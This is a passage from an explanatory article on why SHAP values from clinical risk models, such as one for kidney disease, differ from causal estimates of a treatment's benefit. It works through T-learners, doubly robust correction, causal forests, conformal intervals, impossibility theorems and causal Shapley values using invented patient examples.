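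The insulin prescription therefore raises the estimated benefit of the blood pressure drug from 3.2 points to 8, although insulin does not affect the kidneys. Patients prescribed insulin are at higher risk for some other reason, and the same relative reduction in risk gives higher-risk patients a larger absolute benefit.

The method works only if the relative risk is about the same for everyone, which trials can partly check. *Triglyceride-glucose index, CKM stage, and absolute benefit of intensive blood pressure control* (2026) re-analysed SPRINT, a large trial that compared intensive with standard blood pressure control. It found limited evidence that the relative benefit depended on how advanced participants' heart, kidney and metabolic disease was, or on a blood marker related to insulin resistance. The absolute benefit varied more, most clearly for deaths from any cause. This fits the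 assumption, but a trial can easily miss moderate differences in relative effect between subgroups.

The 40% must also be the risk without treatment. If the model's developers ignored blood pressure drugs that patients started during follow-up, as QRISK3's developers did with statins, the 40% will be too low, and so will the estimated benefit.

Each of the following figures could appear beside the words "blood pressure" on a screen:

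| Figure | Value | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP value | 13 points | The patient's prediction with that of someone who has neither feature, with the difference shared between the features |
| Model change | 20 points | The model's output with the entry "high" and with the entry "normal" |
| Effect estimate | 8 points | The risk of similar patients without the drug and with it |
| Number needed to treat | About 13 patients | The same risks as the effect estimate, expressed as patients treated per case prevented |

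The two 13s are equal by coincidence, and so are two of Mrs Ellis's figures. This drug would lower her 30% risk by 6 points, and her waterfall plot showed +6 for high blood pressure. If the hospital chose another baseline, the +6 would change without affecting the drug's estimated benefit.

The drug reduces the risk by much less than the 20-point change in the model. People with a "normal" entry may never have had high blood pressure, while a patient who starts tablets at 61 may already have years of kidney damage. The tablets may also lower her blood pressure without bringing it to normal. A treatment can also change several features at once, whereas a model change alters one and holds the rest constant. Feuerriegel and colleagues give the example of stopping smoking, which also changes a person's body mass index. Changing only the smoking entry to "no" therefore does not describe the same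 person after quitting.

### Why insulin's 17 points are no reason to stop it

Insulin had a SHAP value of 17 in the same patient, and deleting insulin from her record would lower the model's output by 24 points, from 40% to 16%. The following invented records of 600 patients with high blood pressure would produce exactly those two predictions.

| Patients with high blood pressure | Number | Kidney disease within five years |
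|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, takes insulin | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| Diabetes, does not take insulin | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| No diabetes, does not take insulin | 400 | 40 (10%) |

Of the 500 patients who don't take insulin, 80 (16%) develop kidney disease. A model without diabetes among its features correctly predicts a 40% risk for people on insulin and a 16% risk for everyone else. But among people with diabetes, the risk is 40% with or without insulin, so the estimated effect of insulin on kidney disease is zero. The 24-point difference in predicted risk comes entirely from comparing people who have diabetes with a group who mostly do not. SHAP divides a difference between predictions among the model's features, and that difference already contains this confounding. No choice of baseline or version of SHAP can remove it.

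An effect of zero on kidney disease within five years would not be a reason to stop insulin either. Doctors prescribe insulin to control blood sugar, and other outcomes also matter to the patient. For people who cannot live without insulin, the records contain no comparable untreated patients, so overlap fails and the data cannot provide an estimate.

### A treatment-effect chart from 5.5 million records

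In *Benefits and harms of antihypertensive treatment*, Wang, Koshiaris and colleagues (2026) applied the multiplication method to blood pressure drugs in England. They used the general practice records of 5,578,002 people aged 40 or over whose systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two readings) had reached 130.

The researchers first built a model with 18 features to predict heart attacks, strokes and deaths from cardiovascular disease. They trained it on 1.77 million patients and tested it on the other 3.8 million. In that second group, the number of events over ten years matched the number predicted, and the model gave a patient who had an event a higher risk than one who did not about 83% of the time. Existing models from the same research programme estimated each patient's risk of falls, fainting, fractures, low blood pressure, acute kidney injury and high potassium, the six harms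 considered.

The researchers then combined these risks with relative effects from two meta-analyses of randomised trials to estimate how many events the drugs would prevent or cause if 1,000 patients took them for ten years. On average, the drugs would prevent eight major cardiovascular events (95% confidence interval 1 to 14). They would cause an estimated two more serious falls (95% confidence interval four fewer to ten more). They would also cause more cases of low blood pressure and high potassium than the number of cardiovascular events they prevent, though these harms are usually less serious than a stroke. Wang and colleagues also broke the results down by age, sex, frailty and history of cardiovascular disease.

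A doctor can use such a chart without any software, and it puts benefits and harms on one scale. A SHAP chart for a cardiovascular risk score cannot do this because it contains nothing about falls. But the numbers in the treatment chart depend on choices that it cannot show. The researchers assumed the same relative effect for every patient and every class of drug, though they acknowledged that the risks of kidney injury and high potassium may differ by class. When they took relative effects from observational studies instead of trials, the balance shifted towards harm, especially for kidney injury. They could not rule out that doctors in those studies had prescribed the drugs to sicker people.

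The intervals also reflect only the uncertainty in the relative effects, not any error in the risk models. About a third of the patients were already taking a blood pressure drug, so their starting risk already reflected treatment. The study left out anyone with a reading of 180 or more because the researchers considered treatment always worthwhile at that level.

### Separate models for treated and untreated patients

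If no trial supplies a relative effect, or if the relative effect probably varies, researchers can estimate both risks from patient records. They divide the records into treated and untreated patients and fit a separate outcome model to each group. They then put the new patient's features into both models and subtract:

τ̂(x) = f₁(x) − f₀(x)

Here f₁ is the model for treated patients, f₀ is the model for untreated ones, and the hat marks an estimate. If f₁ gives 32% and f₀ gives 40%, the estimated effect is again an 8-point reduction. Statisticians call this method a T-learner, where the T stands for "two" because it uses two models.

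Small errors matter more in a treatment effect estimate than in a risk score. If f₁ is 2 points too low and f₀ is 2 points too high, neither model looks bad, but the estimated benefit is 12 points instead of 8. Gutman and colleagues warn that the problem is worse when one group is much smaller than the other. A model trained on 50,000 untreated patients can capture details that a model trained on 2,000 treated patients misses, and subtracting their predictions makes those details look like differences in treatment effect.

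An alternative, the S-learner, uses a single model with the treatment as one of its features. Software runs the model with the treatment entry set to "yes", runs it again with "no", and subtracts the second prediction from the first. A model change is calculated the same way. When van Geloven and colleagues switched the medication entry in the PREDICT equations, the result was misleading because a confounder was missing. The same subtraction could have estimated the drug's effect if the model had included every confounder. An S-learner with many features may make little use of the treatment entry, which pushes the estimated effect towards zero.

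Both kinds of model can also use trial data, where random assignment prevents confounding. *Benefit and harm of intensive blood pressure treatment* derives its models from SPRINT data and tests them on data from a second trial, ACCORD. An online calculator uses the models to give each patient's number needed to treat for benefit and for harm.

### The doubly robust correction

Outcome models can be wrong even when the records contain every confounder. A correction called augmented inverse propensity weighting checks their predictions against what happened. Each patient *i* gets a score:

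Γᵢ = f₁(xᵢ) − f₀(xᵢ) + [ Tᵢ / e(xᵢ) ] × [ Yᵢ − f₁(xᵢ) ] − [ (1 − Tᵢ) / (1 − e(xᵢ)) ] × [ Yᵢ − f₀(xᵢ) ]

The average of these scores estimates the average treatment effect. The first two terms give the T-learner's estimate. The third adds back the prediction errors among treated patients, with more weight for those who were unlikely to get the treatment. The fourth makes the corresponding correction for untreated patients.

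Suppose 200 patients share the same features, and half of them take the drug. Kidney disease develops in 32 of the 100 treated patients and 40 of the 100 untreated ones, but the models predict 28% and 42%, a difference of −14 points. The treated patients had four more cases than predicted, which adds 4 points to the estimate. The untreated patients had two fewer, which adds another 2. The corrected estimate is −14 + 4 + 2 = −8 points, which matches the difference between the observed rates of 32% and 40%.

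The correction is called doubly robust because it needs only the outcome models or the propensity model to be right. If the outcome models are right, their errors average out to zero, so wrong weights have little effect on the estimate. If the propensity scores are right, the weighted errors cancel the outcome models' mistakes, as they did here. *A review and evaluation of doubly robust approaches* (Zhang, Lüdtke and Robitzsch, 2026) adds that the records must still include every relevant confounder. In the insulin table, a doubly robust estimate that ignored diabetes would show a 24-point harm, because neither kind of model would account for it.

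Duong, Senadeera and colleagues (2024), in *Utilising causal inference methods to estimate effects and strategise interventions*, used the correction to study exercise and body mass index in 9,052 Australian adults. People who exercised at moderate to high levels had an index 1.62 lower on average. After adjustment for age, income, working hours and other features, the difference was 1.13, so almost a third of the raw difference came from other differences between the groups. However, the survey recorded exercise and weight at the same time, and the correction cannot account for the possibility that some people exercised less because they were heavier.

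The scores are meaningful only as averages. In the example with 200 patients, a treated patient who develops kidney disease has a score of −0.14 + 2 × (1 − 0.28) = 1.30, an impossible increase in risk of 130 percentage points. To get an estimate for one patient, researchers use a DR-learner, which fits a further model to predict the scores from the features and smooths out these extremes.

### Causal forests

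A causal forest is a set of decision trees that divide patients by how much the treatment changes their outcome, instead of by their risk. *The High-benefit Approach* (Inoue, 2025) gives a hypothetical tree in which a treatment reduces adverse events by 3 percentage points among women over 65 but increases them by 2 points among men with a systolic blood pressure below 140.

Sverdrup and colleagues describe the method in two steps. The software first estimates each patient's propensity score, e(x), and her expected outcome whether or not she is treated, m(x). It subtracts these from what happened:

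Ỹᵢ = Yᵢ − m(xᵢ)

T̃ᵢ = Tᵢ − e(xᵢ)

This removes differences in risk and in prescribing that the recorded features explain. If doctors treat 90% of patients like this one, T̃ is 0.1 for a treated patient and −0.9 for an untreated one, so the untreated patient provides much more information about the treatment's effect.

In the second step, the software tests possible splits of the patients, such as at age 25 or a certain blood pressure, and chooses the one that makes the estimated effects in the two groups differ most. It then splits each group again. Within a final group, the estimated effect is the slope of Ỹ on T̃, or ΣT̃Ỹ / ΣT̃². For the 200 patients above, e(x) is 0.5 and m(x) is 0.36, so the slope is −4 / 50 = −0.08, the same 8-point reduction.

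A search for the largest differences will also find some that arose by chance. *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests* (2015) therefore requires each tree to be "honest", meaning that it may use a patient's outcome to choose the splits or to estimate the effects, but not both. A single tree's estimates depend heavily on how the data are divided, so the software grows many trees on different random samples and averages their estimates for the patient.

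Honesty can reduce accuracy because it leaves each tree with fewer patients for each task. *Honesty in Causal Forests* (2025) compared forests with and without it on 7,500 benchmark data sets. Where treatment effects differed strongly and the data were good enough to show this, honest forests could need up to 27% more data for the same accuracy. Honesty is therefore most useful when differences in effect between patients are small or hard to detect, because a forest without it is then most likely to estimate differences that don't exist.

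Inoue and colleagues applied a causal forest to SPRINT. They estimated that intensive treatment lowered cardiovascular risk by 1.65 percentage points among people whom doctors would select because their systolic pressure was 130 or more, and by 9.36 points among people whom the forest expected to benefit. The comparison shows why the patients at highest risk may not be the ones who gain most. The multiplication method excludes this possibility because it assumes a constant relative risk. A gap this large needs checking in other patients, particularly because the other SPRINT re-analysis found little variation in relative effects.

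### How uncertain an effect estimate is

With 100 treated and 100 untreated patients, the 95% confidence interval for the 8-point reduction runs from a reduction of about 21 points to an increase of about 5. With 10,000 in each group, it narrows to a reduction of roughly 7 to 9 points. Gutman and colleagues call this statistical uncertainty and distinguish it from causal uncertainty, which comes from assumptions that nobody can check and does not shrink with more patients. If the insulin table had a million patients but still no column for diabetes, the estimate would be a harm of 24 points with a very narrow interval.

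Sensitivity analysis addresses causal uncertainty by estimating how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to change the conclusion. Feuerriegel and colleagues trace the idea to a 1959 study which showed that hidden confounders could not explain away the effect of smoking on cancer. Researchers assume a limit on the hidden confounding, often by comparison with a known risk factor such as age, and compute the range of effects possible under that limit. If the range includes both benefit and harm, Gutman and colleagues suggest that a recommendation system should make no recommendation and leave the decision to the doctor.

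These intervals are for the average effect among similar patients. Conformal inference can provide an interval for the effect on one person, Y(1) − Y(0), but that interval has to be much wider because the true individual effect on a yes-or-no outcome is always −100, 0 or +100 percentage points.

*Application of Dragonnet and Conformal Inference for Estimating Individualized Treatment Effects* (Lolak, Attia and colleagues, 2025) used the technique to study stroke prevention with antiplatelet drugs, which make blood less likely to clot. The data covered 275,247 patients at a hospital in Thailand who had high blood pressure, diabetes, abnormal blood fats or an irregular heartbeat called atrial fibrillation. About 3.5% of them had a stroke. A neural network called Dragonnet estimated each patient's risk of stroke with and without the drug, and the propensity score.

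To calculate the intervals, the researchers trained a model on half of the data to predict a range for each potential outcome. They used the other half to measure how far real outcomes fell outside the predicted ranges, then widened the ranges enough to reach 95% coverage. In this step, they weighted patients to account for differences between those who took the drug and those who did not. If a patient's outcome without the drug is known, subtracting it from the range for her outcome with the drug gives a range for the drug's effect on her.

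Lolak and colleagues plotted these intervals for 50 patients who were not taking an antiplatelet drug. Three appeared likely to benefit, which the researchers call "a considerable number". But 95% intervals can miss the true effect for one patient in 20, or two or three in 50, so three patients could appear to benefit even if the drug had no effect on any of them.

The estimated reduction in stroke risk averaged 1.5 percentage points for patients with diabetes and 1.6 for those who also had high blood pressure, which means treating more than 60 people to prevent one stroke. The researchers acknowledge that their records may lack some confounders. The features they list do not include smoking or a previous heart attack. A previous heart attack is a common reason to prescribe an antiplatelet drug and also raises the risk of stroke. Conformal intervals do not account for missing confounders,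 so their 95% coverage, like the estimates, depends on the untestable assumption that there are none.

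## What proofs show about the limits of SHAP

Researchers have proved that a SHAP value can give almost no information about how a model's output would change if a patient's blood pressure or age were slightly different. Causal effect estimates, however, depend on assumptions that nobody can fully check. SHAP values avoid most of these assumptions because they describe a model that the hospital can run repeatedly.

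### The same SHAP value can fit opposite models

Take an invented model with one feature, systolic blood pressure. The patient's reading is 150 and the baseline patient's is 120. With only one feature there is nothing to share out, so the SHAP value is the patient's prediction minus the baseline prediction. Here are four versions of the model:

| Model | Risk at 120 (baseline) | Risk at 140 | Risk at 150 (patient) | Risk at 160 | SHAP value |
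|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 25% | 30% | 35% | +10 |
| B | 20% | 35% | 30% | 25% | +10 |
| C | 20% | 30% | 30% | 30% | +10 |
| D | 40% | 25% | 30% | 35% | −10 |

Changing the reading from 150 to 140 lowers the score by 5 points in model A, raises it by 5 in model B and does not change it in model C, yet the reading's SHAP value is +10 in all three. Model D gives the same score as model A at every reading from 140 to 160, but its SHAP value is −10 because its prediction for the baseline patient differs from model A's.

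Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that, with any number of features, a feature's SHAP value doesn't determine how the score responds as that feature moves within a range around the patient's value. For any SHAP value and any such response, some model in the class has both. The proof applies to SHAP and every other feature attribution method with two properties: the values add up to the prediction minus the baseline prediction, and when a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's value depends only on its own function.

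The theorem has two conditions. First, the feature must vary continuously around the patient's value, and some of the baseline data must lie outside the range in question, though one baseline patient with a reading of 120 is enough. Second, the class of models must include ones that combine the chosen behaviour near the patient with straight-line segments elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

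The consequence can be put in terms that clinicians use for diagnostic tests. Suppose a doctor looks only at the SHAP value to judge whether raising a feature would raise the score. If the test has to work for every model in the class, then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss does equally well, with 50% for each. So there is no general guarantee that lowering a feature with a positive SHAP value lowers the score, or that a feature with a value of zero doesn't matter. If model A predicted 30% at a reading of 120, the SHAP value would be zero, but the score would still change with the reading between 140 and 160. Bilodeau and colleagues point to a 2021 study of cancer trials that made the second inference, taking Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's survival result.

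This is a worst-case result, and real models may rarely behave like model B. But such a dip could occur if, for example, doctors treated most patients with readings above 140 and the treatment lowered their risk. Bilodeau and colleagues also studied how often SHAP misleads across families of models. One family includes f(x) = ax² − x, where *a* is a random number from a standard bell curve. Suppose the patient has x = 1, and the baseline group has an average of 0 for x and 0.6 for x². The SHAP value is then 0.4a − 1, while the slope of the model at the patient is 2a − 1. When *a* is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens about 30% of the time, the SHAP value is negative even though raising x raises the output.

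The researchers then ran tests on five data tables and three image collections, none of them clinical. They trained ten neural networks on each, chose 20 cases and changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. In almost every test, SHAP values were close to useless for predicting whether the output would rise and for identifying the features it was sensitive to. The gradient, the model's slope at the chosen case, sometimes did much better on the tables. Many clinical scores use decision trees instead of neural networks, so these results don't show how often SHAP would mislead a clinician.

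The theorem does not cover yes-or-no features such as an insulin prescription, but interactions can cause the same error there. Suppose a model predicts 10% for a patient with neither high blood pressure nor insulin, 40% with high blood pressure only, 45% with insulin only and 40% with both. For the patient with both, high blood pressure has a SHAP value of +12.5 percentage points, but changing the blood pressure entry to "normal" would raise the score from 40% to 45%.

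Changing the entry and running the model again is a more reliable way to find out how the score responds. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that enough runs will detect whether a model is sensitive to a feature, provided its output cannot change too steeply. This can take many runs when several features vary together. In their example with ten features, about 20,000 runs detect a sensitive model more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. A single extra run is enough to show how the score responds to one proposed value of one feature.

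### Additive scores are an exception

The main reply to the theorem is that some models are much simpler than it assumes. An additive model is a sum of functions that each use one feature:

f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d)

Günther and colleagues explain that a feature's SHAP value in such a model is the feature's own function minus that function's average over the baseline group, so other features don't affect it. If age has a SHAP value of 0.5 at 61 and zero at 51, changing a patient's age from 61 to 51 lowers the output by exactly 0.5, whatever else is in the record.

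The guarantee covers differences between SHAP values, so a single positive value still doesn't show whether raising the feature would raise or lower the score. Models A to D are all additive, since each has only one feature. Even in a straight-line model, a positive SHAP value doesn't necessarily mean that raising the feature would raise the score. Poor kidney function raises the risk of kidney failure, so a patient with below-average function gets a positive SHAP value for it, but her score would rise if her kidney function fell further. In a straight-line model, a reader can safely take a feature's SHAP value as the amount that would be subtracted from the output if the feature moved to its baseline average.

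Whether a clinical score is additive depends on its equation and its scale:

| Type of score | Scale on which it is additive |
|---|---|
| Points added up by hand | Points |
| Logistic regression without interaction terms | Log-odds |
| Cox model without interaction terms | Logarithm of the hazard |
| Boosted trees that test one feature each | The model's raw output, often log-odds |
| Deeper trees and most neural networks | Usually none |

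QRISK3 is a Cox model but isn't additive, because its equations let the weight of several features, including smoking, vary with age. The scores in the first four rows also generally stop being additive once software converts them to probabilities. Developers therefore have to choose between an additive scale and percentage points, which clinicians find easier to read than log-odds.

Günther and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect most models to be additive for all patients. A model may still be nearly additive among similar patients, and they prove a version of the guarantee for such groups. Within a group, they measure the variance of each feature's SHAP value among patients with the same value of that feature. If this variance is at most ε for every feature, an additive model can match the original with a mean squared error of at most d²ε, where d is the number of features. With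 20 features, the limit is 400ε, so the guarantee is useful only if patients with the same value of a feature also have very similar SHAP values for it.

### Explanation cards

Günther and colleagues propose "explanation cards" that would show clinicians when a SHAP chart supports the conclusions people naturally draw from it. They list three such conclusions:

- *Stability*: similar patients have similar SHAP values.
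- *Extrapolation*: a patient's score would rise if he were as old as patients with higher SHAP values for age, as the doctor assumed about the 43-year-old.
- *Monotonicity*: if SHAP values rise with age across patients, the predicted risk rises with age.

Stability failed in a random forest trained on heart disease data. Among one patient's 50 nearest neighbours, some people had positive SHAP values for age while others of almost the same age had negative ones. The other two conclusions hold in general only if the model is additive.

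The proposed card begins with the prediction and a description of the patient's 50 nearest neighbours. For each feature, it plots the neighbours' SHAP values and draws a line through them. The software then takes each neighbour, varies the feature while holding the others fixed, and records how the prediction changes. Two dotted lines mark the largest and smallest changes. The plot is a fair guide to how the score would respond if the dotted lines are close together, but the doctor should not use it for that purpose if they are far apart.

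The dotted lines come from running the model again, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. They are therefore more trustworthy than the SHAP values they surround, and a doctor may not need the SHAP values at all. The "similar patients" can also differ widely. In one card, they are men aged 29 to 62 with cholesterol between 157 and 325.

Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP values become "informative" when the card also states limits on how much those values vary among neighbours. This standard is easy to meet. For a patient with a predicted risk of 30%, the limits need only total less than 70 percentage points, which rules out only a predicted risk of 100% for a neighbour.

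Besides the three listed misreadings, the researchers mention in a footnote that people also commonly mistake a SHAP value for a real-world cause. They set this error aside because their imagined doctor only wants to decide whether to trust the model. A doctor could therefore read a card that correctly confirms that a score rises with an insulin prescription, and still conclude that insulin damages the kidneys. The researchers have not yet tested the cards on users.

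### What correlated features do

The proofs so far do not depend on correlations between features, which cause further trouble. Conditional SHAP, as an earlier example showed, can give points to a feature that the model never uses. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, work out how many. Suppose a model adds β for each unit of feature 2 and ignores feature 1, but feature 2 is on average α units higher for each unit of feature 1. With both features measured from their averages, conditional SHAP gives

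φ₁ = ½αβx₁ and φ₂ = βx₂ − ½αβx₁

For example, a model might add half a percentage point of risk for each unit of blood pressure and ignore age. Blood pressure rises on average by half a unit per year of age. A patient who is 20 years older than average, with a blood pressure 16 units above average, has a predicted risk 8 points above average. Conditional SHAP gives 2.5 of those points to age and 5.5 to blood pressure.

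Interventional SHAP would assign age a value of zero, but its values can depend on what the model predicts for patients who could not exist. Suppose everyone who takes insulin has a diabetes diagnosis on record. Two models predict a risk of 10% for patients with no diagnosis who don't take insulin, 20% for those with a diagnosis who don't take insulin, and 40% for those with a diagnosis who do. The models differ only for patients who take insulin without a diagnosis, where the first predicts 30% and the second 60%.

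| | Insulin without diabetes | SHAP value for diabetes | SHAP value for insulin |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 30% | +10 | +20 |
| Second model | 60% | −5 | +35 |

The charts show SHAP values for a patient with both features, compared with one who has neither. The two models make the same prediction for every real patient, so no accuracy test could distinguish them, yet diabetes appears to raise the risk in one chart and lower it in the other. Günther and colleagues cite research showing that someone could use this weakness to manipulate SHAP explanations.

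### Causal Shapley values

Heskes and colleagues try to resolve the problem by using knowledge of which features cause which. In their method, the output for a set S of revealed features is

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ]

The "do" means the calculation sets those features to the patient's values, instead of selecting patients who already have them. Setting a patient's age to 81 would change her expected blood pressure, but setting her blood pressure would not change her age.

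In the age example, causal Shapley values are the same as conditional SHAP values, 2.5 for age and 5.5 for blood pressure, but the 2.5 can now be interpreted as age's share of an indirect effect on the prediction through blood pressure. If an unrecorded common cause explained the correlation instead, causal Shapley values would give all 8 points to the feature that the model uses. Conditional SHAP would still split them, because its calculation is the same in both situations. A further, "asymmetric" version, which uses only orders in which causes come before their effects, would give age 5 points and blood pressure 3.

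Heskes and colleagues argue that people explain events by comparing them with what is normal in the circumstances. They illustrate this with bicycle rentals in Washington on two days in 2012, one in October and one in December, both at about 13 degrees. Interventional SHAP gave almost the same explanation for both days. Causal Shapley values reflected that 13 degrees is cool for October and warm for December. In medicine, such values might distinguish a high blood pressure reading at age 35 from the same reading at 75. The researchers did not test whether users prefer or understand such explanations, and called for studies to find out.

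The method needs a partial causal order, such as age before blood pressure. For features at the same level of that order, the user must also decide whether a common cause or mutual influence explains their correlation. Doctors could often provide this information for four features, but they would find it hard to do so for a model with hundreds.

Even with a correct causal order, the values add up to the model's prediction minus the average prediction. Knowing how features affect each other, and hence the score, does not change what the model learned about kidney disease. If a model uses insulin as a proxy for unrecorded diabetes, setting the insulin entry to "yes" raises its output, so insulin still gets points.

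### do-SHAP and the benefit of a drug

A related method called do-SHAP can go further and explain the outcome itself. It replaces the model's output with the expected outcome, Y:

v(S) = E[ Y | do(S = s) ]

Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025), in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, distinguish two uses of do-Shapley values. If Y is a model's output, the values divide a prediction among the features, as before. If Y is the real outcome, they divide the difference between the expected outcome with every feature set to the patient's value and the average outcome in the population. In the second use, insulin would get no points for kidney disease if it had no effect on the kidneys.

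This requires a full causal diagram of the features and the outcome. The data must also be sufficient to estimate the outcome for every set of features the calculation uses, which is called identifiability. If diabetes is missing from the records, for example, the effect of insulin is generally not identifiable. Ordinary SHAP would still produce a number in that case, but Parafita and colleagues say software for this method should stop with an error.

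Earlier versions of do-SHAP needed a separate formula for each set of features. Parafita and colleagues instead train one causal model that they can use to answer all the identifiable questions. In simulations where they supplied the correct diagram, the more flexible causal models gave estimates close to the true values, while ordinary SHAP values were clearly different. They warn that the method is sensitive to errors in the diagram. It is also slow, as their fastest version took 21 minutes to explain one case with 100 features.

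A do-SHAP value for a drug is still not the drug's benefit. Suppose a blood pressure drug lowers the five-year risk of kidney disease from 40% to 32% in people with diabetes, and from 16% to 12.8% in everyone else. Half the population has diabetes and, independently, half takes the drug, so the average risk is 25.2%. For a patient with diabetes who takes the drug, the calculation is:

| Order | Points for the drug | Points for diabetes |
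|---|---|---|
| Drug first | 22.4 − 25.2 = −2.8 | 32 − 22.4 = 9.6 |
| Diabetes first | 32 − 36 = −4 | 36 − 25.2 = 10.8 |
| Average (do-SHAP value) | −3.4 | 10.2 |

The drug lowers this patient's risk by 8 points, but its do-SHAP value is only −3.4. One reason is that the comparison group already includes people who take the drug. Another is that do-SHAP averages over the orders in which the patient's features can be introduced, including one where the drug comes before the diabetes, so it mixes in the smaller benefit for people without diabetes. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe needs the 8-point figure, which anyone with a causal model good enough for do-SHAP could estimate directly from that model.

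### SHAP values for an estimated treatment effect

Researchers also apply ordinary SHAP to models that estimate treatment effects. For example, *A pseudo-outcome-based framework to analyze treatment heterogeneity in survival data* (2024) uses KernelSHAP to show which features contribute to each patient's estimated effect. A patient's SHAP values add up to the difference between that patient's estimated effect and the average.

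In the drug example, the drug reduces risk by 5.6 points on average and by 8 points in people with diabetes, so diabetes has a SHAP value of −2.4. The negative value means a larger benefit, whereas in a chart of the risk score the bar for diabetes would be positive. The average reduction of 5.6 points is included in the starting value of the treatment effect chart, not in any bar. A patient whose bars are all zero would still benefit by 5.6 points, but a doctor might easily conclude from the chart that the drug does nothing for her.

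Such a chart also cannot show whether the researchers dealt with confounding. Brockschmidt, Thies and colleagues (2026), in *ConfoundingSHAP*, point out that a confounder can disappear from it altogether. If severe illness raises the risk by 10 points both with and without the treatment, it cancels out when the effect model subtracts one risk from the other. Its SHAP value is then zero, even if doctors mostly treat the sickest patients and the raw comparison is badly biased. The meaning of a SHAP chart thus depends on the model behind it:

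| Model that SHAP explains | What the values divide |
|---|---|
| Risk score | Why this patient's predicted risk differs from the baseline |
| Propensity score | Why this patient was more or less likely to get the treatment |
| Treatment effect | Why this patient's estimated benefit or harm differs from the average |

Brockschmidt and colleagues propose a separate calculation for confounding, which divides the gap between the raw treated–untreated difference and the fully adjusted effect among the recorded features. In data from a randomised HIV trial, the values were close to zero, as they should be. The method treats adjustment for all recorded features as correct, so it cannot reveal an unrecorded confounder.

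SHAP can also explain differences in treatment effect that are not real. In *Using Individualized Treatment Effects to Assess Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (2025), researchers simulated a treatment that worked equally well for everyone, with 30 biomarkers per patient. An unbiased method would rank each biomarker first about 3% of the time. When they applied SHAP to a random forest, some continuous biomarkers ranked first in about 15% of the simulations, while those with a few categories rarely did. The researchers attribute this to the forest, which favours continuous features, and not to SHAP. A clinician looking at a SHAP chart would still see a biomarker that seems to predict who benefits, and the SHAP values would not show that the pattern came from noise.

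## Tests against known causes and trial data

Researchers who simulate patients choose what causes the disease and how much each patient gains from treatment, so they can compare a SHAP chart or an effect estimate with the truth. For real patients, the nearest substitute is a randomised trial, which shows the average treatment effect in any large enough group.

### A SHAP chart in a population with known causes

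Carriero and colleagues simulated their kidney patients from a seven-variable causal diagram containing the mediator, collider and confounder described earlier. In the diagram, high blood pressure, age and diabetes directly cause kidney disease, smoking causes it only by raising blood pressure, and no variable lowers any patient's risk.

The researchers trained a model on 20,000 of these patients, all in hospital. They used XGBoost, which builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. The features were the same four as Mrs Ellis's. The model's AUROC, the usual name for the ranking measure given earlier, was 0.80. They then used TreeSHAP to calculate SHAP values for a bee-swarm plot, with 5,000 of the training patients as background data.

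In the plot, insulin came first, smoking came last, and greater age appeared to lower the risk. Only high blood pressure looked the way a doctor who knew the diagram would expect. The other three results were misleading, each for a different reason.

Smoking ranked last because blood pressure mediates its effect on kidney disease. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of smokers and 30% of non-smokers have high blood pressure, and that kidney disease affects 30% of people with high blood pressure and 10% of everyone else. The risk is then 22% for smokers and 16% for non-smokers, so smoking adds 6 percentage points. But among people with high blood pressure, the risk is 30% whether or not they smoke, and among everyone else it is 10%. Adding smoking to a model that already includes blood pressure therefore does not improve its predictions. If the developers had left blood pressure out,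 smoking would have ranked higher, even though its effect on kidney disease would have been the same.

Age looked protective because a hospital stay is a collider, and the model learned only from people in hospital. Another set of invented figures shows how this can reverse a pattern:

| | Younger people | Older people |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the population | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| With kidney disease | 50 (5%) | 100 (10%) |
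| In hospital, with kidney disease | 25 | 60 |
| In hospital, without kidney disease | 19 | 180 |
| Share of hospital patients with kidney disease | 57% | 25% |

Older people have twice the risk of younger people in the population but less than half their risk among hospital patients, because so many older patients are in hospital for other reasons. The model therefore correctly gives older patients in that hospital lower scores. In a general practice, where patients are not selected by hospital admission, the same model would overestimate everyone's risk and rank younger people as higher risk than older people, who actually have twice the risk.

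Insulin ranked first because diabetes, a confounder, was not among the model's features, as in the earlier table of 600 patients. Carriero and colleagues expect that insulin would lose most of its importance if diabetes were included.

### Describing a model and explaining a disease

Carriero and colleagues interpret these results using the statistician Galit Shmueli's 2010 distinction between description, prediction and explanation. A description summarises patterns in data, a prediction model estimates the risk of new patients, and an explanation identifies what causes the outcome and therefore what would happen if someone intervened. A risk model learns the patterns in its training patients and SHAP recovers those patterns, so the researchers conclude that a SHAP chart is a description, even though the field calls such methods "explainable AI".

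The impossibility theorem showed that SHAP can fail to describe how a model responds to changes. This argument would hold even if SHAP described the model perfectly. It also applies to an easy-to-read regression with four coefficients. Epidemiologists call the mistake of reading every coefficient as a causal effect the "Table 2 fallacy", after the table where papers often list them. A researcher can choose the features so that one coefficient estimates a causal effect, but the same choice rarely works for the others. In the kidney example, a model that estimates the effect of blood pressure must include blood pressure, which hides the effect of smoking.

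Carriero and colleagues accept that a chart that only describes a model can still help people find its errors, and they list auditing and generating hypotheses among the good reasons to produce one. But they warn against judging a model by whether its chart looks medically plausible. A doctor who saw the age result might think the model had age backwards, and a developer who "corrected" it would make the predictions worse for that hospital's patients. Insulin is the feature most likely to mislead, even though its result looks plausible.

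The case for using SHAP to find errors is stronger for developers than for doctors at the bedside, because developers can investigate what they see. The odd age result should lead a developer to ask how patients got into the data, and the answer would show that the model is unsuitable for general practice. A doctor in a ten-minute appointment usually can't find that out.

The simulation shows that these misreadings can happen in a model that predicts well, but not how often they do, because the researchers designed the diagram to contain one example of each pattern. Carriero and colleagues point out that a full causal diagram is rarely available to distinguish such patterns in real models.

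### When doctors treat the patients who will gain most

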